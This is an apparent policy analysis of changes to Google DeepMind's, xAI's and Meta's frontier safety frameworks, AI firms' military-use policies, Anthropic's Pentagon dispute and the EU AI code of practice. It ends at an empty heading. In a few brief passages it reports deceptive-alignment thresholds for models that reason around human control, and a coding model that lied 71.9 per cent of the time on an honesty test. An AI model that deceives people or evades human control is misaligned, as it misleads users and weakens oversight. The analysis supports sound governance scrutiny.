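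Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, but the new definitions are harder to test. There is a case for a narrower focus, since the company had described its earlier thresholds as conservative and admitted that it was unclear how far they corresponded to real-world harm. However, the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons became wider, and now covers help to attackers with medium as well as low resources.

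The duties after release also became weaker. Under version 2.0, a model's safety case "will be updated" through further attacks on the model and new threat analysis. Under version 3.0, it "may be updated" if monitoring makes this necessary, although an internal body must review any material update.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind gave three councils as examples of who would approve its response when a model neared a threshold. It made one of them, the AGI Safety Council, responsible for periodic reviews of how the company was carrying out the framework. Version 3.0 replaced the councils' names with "the appropriate governance function". Google (2026), an update on the company's responsible AI work, does name some bodies, including a Launch Review forum that approves model releases and a council of senior managers and members of the parent company's board. But the framework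 no longer commits Google DeepMind to using any particular body.

### Rivals' models as a reason

Stelling and colleagues report that version 3.0 newly allows Google DeepMind to justify releases by comparison with competitors. The wording they quote does not appear in the text, but their description is accurate. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. The company reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

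Version 2.0 had no such provision for releases, but it did have one for security. Google DeepMind could lower the recommended protection for a model's weights if the model was not meaningfully different from others that were already widely available, and if those models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 dropped the second condition. It gives weaker security for the other models as an example of a sufficient reason to lower the protection.

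This is looser than OpenAI's clause on rivals, because Google DeepMind does not have to acknowledge the comparison publicly or stay safer than the other company. The comparison is only one of several considerations, though. For models that could accelerate AI research, it affects the security requirement but is not a listed ground for release.

Version 3.0 also omits version 2.0's statement that, if the available safeguards were not good enough, the company's plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Because of the word "may", this was never a firm commitment to pause. Version 3.0 still requires an approved safety case before outside release of a model past a threshold, and it still describes the security that would make further development acceptable.

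### What Google DeepMind added

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier, so the two frameworks moved in opposite directions on this risk. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a lot.

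Version 2.0 required an approved safety case before a model became generally available. Version 3.0 extends that requirement to any external deployment and, for models that reach an AI research threshold, to large-scale use inside the company.

The Future of Life Institute is only partly right to credit the updated framework with also adding misalignment. Version 2.0 already had two levels, called "deceptive alignment", for models able to use reasoning to get around human control. Version 3.0 kept almost the same definitions, called them "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk. Its new rules for internal use do cover misaligned models, but only once those models reach an AI research threshold.

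Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April, largely fixed this. It introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the main thresholds and apply to harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other adopts the definition previously used for the first misalignment level. If a model reaches this second level, the company will now periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use, and apply further safeguards if that risk is unacceptable.

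Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for misuse thresholds from RAND's second level to a new "2+" that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. Anthropic had narrowed its own standard on insiders a year earlier. In version 3.0, a model past a threshold posed acceptable risk "if, for example", it met certain conditions. Google DeepMind deleted "for example" in version 3.1, which makes the conditions read as requirements.

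In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the research organisation GovAI calls the update a meaningful improvement but finds its new governance section thin, because it does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The post also welcomes that Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not seem to have written a separate document for legal compliance.

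### When a new version needs new tests

Version 3.1 loosened a clause soon after a dispute about it. Version 3.0 had required a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

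The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Version 3.0 required Google to carry out an assessment but not to publish it, so Google did not break the rule if it ran adequate further tests.

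Two months later, version 3.1 required reassessment only if Google also believed that the increase in capability could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 had included this possibility as the explanation for the rule, not as a condition for applying it. There is no evidence that the dispute caused the change, but the new wording would have made Google's position in February much easier to defend.

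Google DeepMind also replaced its promise to update the framework at least once a year with a promise to review it. The change is harmless if a review finds nothing to fix. The company lists version 3.1 on its frontier safety page.

### xAI between February and August 2025

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller version in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft committed the company to having outside teams attack its safeguards. In August xAI wrote only that it "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, and no commitment to outside testing of safeguards remained. The draft had also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. That became "we may notify".

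The August text also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. The draft was the only framework xAI had at the time, although the company had promised in Seoul to have one by February. xAI could argue that a draft is not a commitment, and Gallagher describes this one as largely placeholders. Because xAI dropped the thresholds a month after exceeding them, it is hard to tell whether it was correcting them or avoiding them.

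Other parts of the August version are stronger than most competitors' frameworks. It describes five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this the best such analysis in any of the twelve frameworks. It protects employees who report breaches. It also sets an easily understood limit by ruling out deployment of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

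About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. Gallagher reports that xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This explanation resembles OpenAI's reading of its misalignment clause. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. xAI's next relevant model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.

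By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted xAI among five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks as US and European legal deadlines approached. It still found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

### Meta's framework and its successor

Meta's 2025 framework was unusually concrete. For each catastrophic outcome, it described how the harm would happen and which abilities a model would need. One scenario was a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, carried out for much less than criminals charge or in a very short time. Meta also clearly promised to stop development if its safeguards failed.

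However, as Stelling and colleagues point out, the promise applied only to a model that met Meta's "uniquely enable" test, so it depended on when the model was finished as well as what it could do. Meta might have had to stop if it had finished a dangerous model in March, but might not have if it had finished the same model in June, after a rival released something similar in May.

The study gives Meta 50 per cent for this promise, the joint highest mark. xAI gets the same mark for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". The equal scores are not very informative, because Meta's promise is clear but has a narrow trigger, while xAI's has a broad trigger but is vague.

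The Future of Life Institute credits Meta's 2026 framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and analyses threats, and with provisions on loss of control. METR had found that the earlier version did not list models that automate AI research. But the institute also includes Meta among the companies that weakened or withdrew a promise to pause, and recommends measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework. On this account, Meta's revision, like Anthropic's, covered and explained more but weakened the promise to pause.

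### The AI Safety Index

The institute's finding comes from the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to 3 June, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they chose. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

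| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The framework grades are not wholly independent of SaferAI's approach, because the index uses the same four headings for this area. The grades are also based on more than a company's published text. Z.ai and Alibaba have published no framework, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. A change in the overall grade does not necessarily mean that a company's behaviour changed, since this edition added two indicators, one on major safety incidents and one on military use.

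The institute's finding about pause commitments covers four companies in one sentence, but it fits some of their texts better than others. It fits Anthropic's best. OpenAI removed its fixed limit on the risk of a released model and added a clause on rivals, but kept a duty to halt development at the Critical level. Google DeepMind removed a sentence that had mentioned a hold only as a possibility, so "pledges to pause unilaterally" overstates what it had promised. All three companies' texts did become weaker on this point, as the institute found.

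The panel's make-up has drawn an objection. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panellists share its worries, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. This is a good reason to be wary of the absolute grades, since a panel less worried about extinction might not have given every company a D+ or worse for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling extremely capable systems. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the most worried panellists graded most harshly. The objection applies less to the finding on pause commitments, which a sceptic can check by reading the old and new frameworks.

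Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose published weights let customers adapt them and build in the controls they need. Mistral added that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

This is partly true, because one of the indicators concerns protecting a model's safeguards from fine-tuning (further training), which is much harder when anyone can download the weights. But open release doesn't explain Mistral's F for its safety framework. A company that releases weights can still publish the conditions under which it would not release them, and Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework. It was also one of four companies that did not answer the survey, along with Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek.

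### What change logs and Watchtower can detect

An index that appears twice a year is too slow to catch most revisions as they happen. Companies' own change logs are quicker but selective. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 ends with the dates of earlier versions and links to them, but doesn't list what changed. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their changes, but Anthropic's log left out the wider exception for rivals in version 2.0, and OpenAI's left out the weaker wording on audits. Readers still need to compare the full texts to find every change.

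The Midas Project does this kind of work on a public dashboard called Watchtower, which tracks changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. How much it can establish depends on what companies publish. The xAI case was simple to check because xAI had published a numerical limit and the model's score was available. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the evidence was an admission on page 29 of OpenAI's report. With Deep Think, the Midas Project had only a benchmark score, the timing of the next release and a spokesperson's statement that Google had done further tests.

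A tracker cannot record a company's unpublished evaluations or its private decisions that a rule does not apply, and it cannot show whether a safeguard works. The Midas Project is also a campaigning group looking for failures, so its list of violations is not a balanced sample of what companies do. The list would not include improvements such as Google DeepMind's new misalignment rule.

Counting violations also favors vague frameworks, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a precise promise. xAI's limit on lying made its breach visible within about a week, while Google DeepMind's phrase "sufficient uplift" gives outsiders almost nothing to compare with a test result. SaferAI's scoring marks vague frameworks down, so it makes sense to read its scores alongside violation counts.

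Auditors with access to internal records could check some of what trackers cannot, including whether Google ran the tests it described. But Gallagher argues that an audit is worth little if a company wrote undemanding rules for itself, because the company will pass. Gallagher prefers the model used in American financial accounting, where an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes standards that companies have to meet.

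## Limits on military use

A safety framework sets the conditions for releasing a model, while a usage policy sets out what customers may do with it. In 2023 OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies banned all military use, and Google had a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google relaxed their rules. A year later Anthropic refused to relax its rules further, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded it from defence contracts.

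### Four changes in thirteen months

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The version OpenAI published that day still banned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) mentions only clearer wording and more guidance on particular services.

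A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had been unclear whether the old ban covered useful projects, such as the cybersecurity tools OpenAI was working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That is a fair reason to exempt defensive software, but OpenAI removed the entire ban on military use. An army could now use ChatGPT for anything from paperwork to intelligence analysis, provided the work didn't count as developing or using weapons.

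Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions to it. From June 2024 it let selected government agencies use its Claude models for foreign intelligence analysis, but kept its ban on designing or using weapons. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and by February 2026 the military was also using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations.

In November 2024, Meta also made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, letting them use Llama, its family of downloadable models, despite terms that prohibited military use and espionage. It argued that America and its democratic allies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. The ban was hard to enforce because anyone could download the weights, and researchers linked to the Chinese army had already adapted an early version.

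Google's pledge dated from 2018, when thousands of employees petitioned against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned. The company then published principles listing applications it would not pursue. The entry on weapons covered technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (Data Center Dynamics). Another entry covered surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

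On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of prohibited AI uses. In its place, the company promised "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). The new wording could well permit a targeting system used by a lawful army under human supervision, which the old list would probably have ruled out.

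### The companies' reasons

Google gave two main reasons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that AI had evolved rapidly since 2018 and that there was a global competition for leadership in AI. Fortune (2025) reports that they thought democracies should win this competition, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

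The point about technology is a weak defence of this change. The 2018 pledge allowed the many harmless military uses of a general-purpose model. It ruled out technology meant mainly to injure people, and that category hasn't become harder to recognise. The argument about democracies is stronger, because an army that refuses to use AI may lose to one that does. But this is a reason to supply democratic armies with models, and it does little to settle what they should be allowed to do with them.

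Critics objected to the substance and vagueness of the new rules. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that OpenAI's revision put legality ahead of safety. Much of what armies do is lawful, she pointed out, but language models make things up and reproduce biases, which could lead to more civilian deaths in war. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought it would be disingenuous to help run a "warfighting" platform while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons, since command systems are part of how weapons work. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that Google had replaced specific promises with vague language about pursuing AI responsibly.

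### What Anthropic refused

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not agree to two of them, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Two days earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

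He argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model can combine them into a detailed picture of every American's life. A contract that allows every lawful use would therefore allow this kind of surveillance.

Amodei's objection on weapons was narrower. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought even fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might prove critical to national defence. But he considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Khlaaf had said something similar about military use in general. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability, but he wrote that the department had not accepted.

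According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over industry, to force the company to drop the restrictions. He said the last two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential.

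The two sides disagree about how far Anthropic's restrictions went. Amodei wrote that the restrictions had not hindered the military's use of Claude and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, claimed in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the dispute covered much more of the military's ordinary work than Amodei's two exceptions suggest.

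### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day after Amodei's refusal. It announced three "red lines" ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound the same as Anthropic's, but the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is looser. It allows "all lawful purposes" and prohibits the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the government's existing rules largely determine where this red line falls.

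OpenAI argued that its contract also locks in the current versions of those rules, so a later change in the law would not loosen the contract's limits. The published excerpt supports this best for the directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. The excerpt also names several laws that restrict surveillance, including the Fourth Amendment and the National Security Act of 1947, but does not state that later changes to them would leave the contract unaffected. It refers to other laws and directives only as "applicable".

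OpenAI put more weight on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety filters, and its own cleared staff are involved. The company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. The cloud-only restriction is a real obstacle for a drone that has to operate without a data link, but less of one for a drone that stays connected or for software that picks targets at headquarters.

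The surveillance clause became stricter within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for the use of purchased records, the example Amodei had given of his concern. On 2 March OpenAI published an addition that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave some latitude. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the models.

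OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, and it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. If the department held to the position Amodei described, Google and xAI would have had to accept "any lawful use".

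### The designation and the courts

President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and on 4 March the company received a letter confirming the designation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military kept using them in the Iran war after talks had collapsed.

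The Pentagon had based its designation of Anthropic on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in separate courts with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

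The second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and did not require Anthropic to have intended harm. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. That claim conflicts with Amodei's account.

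The majority also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That reasoning also applies to other leading developers, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's contract gives it full discretion over its safety filters, so a future defence secretary could make much the same case against OpenAI. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. Even so, a company that negotiates over safeguards now knows that refusing a term can lead to exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain as well as the loss of the contract.

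On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

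The second designation stands for now. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed a figure. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November.

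### Competition, government demand or a change of view

Competition between developers can't easily explain the first change, because OpenAI dropped its military ban before Anthropic, Meta or Google had relaxed theirs, and the project it mentioned was with a Pentagon agency. Google changed its principles last, so it may have been catching up, but it had been seeking Pentagon business long before then. Markey's letter cites a 2021 *Wired* article on the subject.

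Government demand fits the order of events better, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Pentagon also wanted Google's help in 2018 and Google gave way to its staff instead. By 2025 the company was more willing to help. Its leaders may have become more worried about China or less concerned about opposition from employees. The revision also came weeks after Google's chief executive attended Trump's inauguration. We can't tell from the public reasons which of these mattered most, since Google would have published much the same blog post whether its change of view was sincere or commercial.

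The 2026 dispute is clearer. The Pentagon made an explicit demand, and competition strengthened its position because other developers could replace Claude. If they had all refused the same two uses, the department would have had to compromise or do without the leading models. Anthropic's refusal is also the best evidence that a company's views can matter, since it held to them even though doing so hurt it considerably. But Anthropic had supported defence work for years and still did, refusing only those two uses.

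### The limits that remain

| Company | Earlier limit | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use; no weapons development | Weapons ban remains, with case-by-case exceptions; no mass domestic surveillance; no force without "appropriate human judgment" (2026) |
| Anthropic | General usage policy, including a ban on weapons design | Defence work by contract, except mass domestic surveillance and, for now, fully autonomous weapons (2026) |
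| Meta | No military use or espionage | Same rule, with an exception for US defence agencies and contractors (2024) |
| Google | No weapons; no surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight and respect for international law and human rights (2025) |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have converged in that each has had stricter rules for the public than for the government customers it approves. Google instead removed its specific prohibitions for everyone. All four now accept military customers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic have named particular military uses they refuse to support.

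OpenAI and Anthropic still differ on autonomous weapons. In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for national security work that do not require a human decision on every action. Under these principles, it may be enough for people to decide what type of target a system can attack, where and for how long. For example, a commander might order drones to destroy any tank they find in a certain valley over the next two hours, and let the drones choose the individual tanks. OpenAI's principles could allow this after close review. Anthropic's limit would probably rule it out because the drones select and attack the targets themselves, although the Pentagon could argue that the commander is still involved.

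OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes the February red lines as consistent with these principles. They are compatible, since a contract can be stricter than a general policy, but "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" is much firmer than a principle that depends on what counts as appropriate. The newer phrase is also close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy and a former senior Pentagon official, used similar words in April, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026).

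OpenAI expects its decisions on individual projects to gradually clarify the phrase, much as case law does. It has promised to share those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, but has not promised to publish them. It also supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would set limits that a company could not waive for a customer.

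## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the severe risks their models create, regardless of what they have promised elsewhere. The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, so thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice to supply the detail. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025. They softened several provisions that companies had opposed but tightened the rule on when a company must stop.

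### What the AI Act requires

The duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This is risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, could seriously affect the EU market, public safety or fundamental rights, and can spread as other companies build on the model. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

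The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces the four duties in Article 55. Developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattacks. Article 55 does not specify how dangerous a model is allowed to be or how much testing is enough.

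The AI Act is a product-safety law, and such laws normally leave details like these to harmonised standards, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. According to its first draft, the code is a bridge until standards for general-purpose models exist.

Companies don't have to sign the code. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), those that decline must show in another way that they comply with the Act, and may face closer scrutiny. Even for companies that sign, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

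### Who wrote the code

The AI Office appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists independence, including the absence of financial interests, among the selection criteria. Nine of the thirteen were responsible for the chapter on safety and security, which covers only models with systemic risk. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models more widely.

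An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft then drew 354 responses and the second 336. In *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, puts the number of contributors at more than 1,000, including developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The drafters missed the AI Act's deadline of early May 2025 by about two months.

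### The risks that companies must assess

The first draft required companies to treat six things as systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, shortened the list to five by moving automated research into a broader category called "loss of human oversight", so the list still covered every subject. The second draft also required companies to consider other dangers, such as major accidents and invasions of privacy, which had been optional in the first.

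The third draft made a larger change by moving discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to assess. The final text also left discrimination off the mandatory list, which has four entries: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Companies must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the final text kept by one of the vice-chairs, sets out the procedure. A company lists risks that its model might pose, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. It must set measurable thresholds for the four mandatory risks, but not for another risk it finds to be systemic, such as discrimination, if thresholds would be unsuitable.

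The final list is therefore looser on discrimination, although the required search for other risks is stricter than anything in the first draft. The change can be defended on legal grounds, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities and a company can discriminate on a large scale with a fairly simple model. But the Act's definition also mentions fundamental rights and a model's reach, so the drafters could also have defended keeping discrimination on the list.

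### Outside evaluation

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or a suitable third party. It left open when such testing would be unnecessary and who would be qualified to do it.

The second draft of the code required outside assessment of a risk only if the company lacked the expertise to assess it, or could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could assess the risk itself. Assessors had to have relevant expertise, handle information securely and be sufficiently independent of the company. The company could disagree with their conclusions as long as it recorded the disagreement.

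The drafters explained these changes in unusual detail. Developers had told them that there were few competent assessors, that mandatory assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become a system of pre-release approval. Other contributors wanted mandatory testing. The second draft was a compromise that was clearer than the first but imposed a much narrower duty.

After the third draft, some industry groups called its outside risk assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. The think tank interface, by contrast, wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

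The final version is closer to interface's position than the second draft was, and a company's own expertise no longer helps it avoid outside testing. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies must use independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one, or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

The rules for testing after release also became more specific. Companies must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that last version, evaluators may learn more about the model's refusals than about its capabilities. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A proposed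 target in the second draft had allowed a 60-day notice period.

### Quantified risk levels

The first draft required companies to sort dangers into tiers of severity, including at least one for dangers that would be intolerable without safeguards. It gave no numbers, and the drafters asked readers whether a consensus on the tiers was forming.

In December they proposed a long list of numerical targets. For the highest tier of risk, 80 per cent of a company's evaluations would have to be state of the art. Engineering hours spent drawing out a model's abilities would have to average 75 per cent of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project. Large companies would devote 10 per cent of their research hours to exploratory safety work.

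These targets measured a company's effort and the quality of its tests but did not set the level of risk it could accept. An outsider could have used them to catch a company that skimped on testing, but a company could also have met the target for hours with poor work. The third draft removed all of them, and the drafters said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. This was a loss, because "state of the art" is much harder to check than a percentage.

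The second draft also called for companies to define their tiers on a fixed and comparable scale where possible. The final text's rules on thresholds omit this. Each company defines its own tiers based on what models can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The tiers must also be measurable, a stricter requirement than in the first draft or most company frameworks.

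Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may use numbers, such as a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros, or a label such as "moderate". Two companies could judge the same model very differently and both use an approved format.

### Models similar to ones already judged safe

All versions of the code allow companies to do less for a model that closely resembles a safe one, because testing every minor update from scratch would waste effort. Close resemblance is hard to define. The first draft referred to models with the same high-impact capabilities as others that companies had already deployed safely. That wording could have let a developer do less for a new model that matched a rival's in ability but had weaker safeguards, although the draft also required "appropriate mitigations".

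The second draft treated two models as similar only if their design, training, capabilities, safeguards and expected use all matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. A company in doubt could ask the AI Office. This definition was much clearer, although companies would not actually survey researchers before each release.

The third draft introduced the term "safe originator models", and the final text uses "similarly safe or safer" models and compares them one risk at a time. If a company updates a model so that it writes better attack software but is no more useful for biology, the company might avoid new outside tests on biological weapons but would still need them for cyberattacks.

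The exemption now also limits outside researchers' access after release. The second draft let them study any systemic-risk model. Under the final text, a company need not give them the special access described above for a risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer. If the company has misjudged the similarity, the people best placed to notice may lack the access they need.

The code also exempts companies from its security rules for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible to a point, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But it means that a company's duty to protect a model can end when another developer releases the weights of a more capable one.

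| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Change from first to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risks | Six | Five, and others to consider | Discrimination becomes optional | Four, and a search for others | Looser on discrimination; stricter on the search |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" testing | Only if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Still required in some form | Required, with two exemptions | Clearer, with defined exemptions |
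| Quantified levels | Tiers without numbers | Tiers and numerical targets | Targets removed | Measurable tiers set by each company | Stricter, but looser than December |
| Similar models | Same capabilities as a safely deployed model | Close match in every respect | "Safe originator models" | "Similarly safe or safer", risk by risk | Clearer; also limits access after release |

### Who influenced the text

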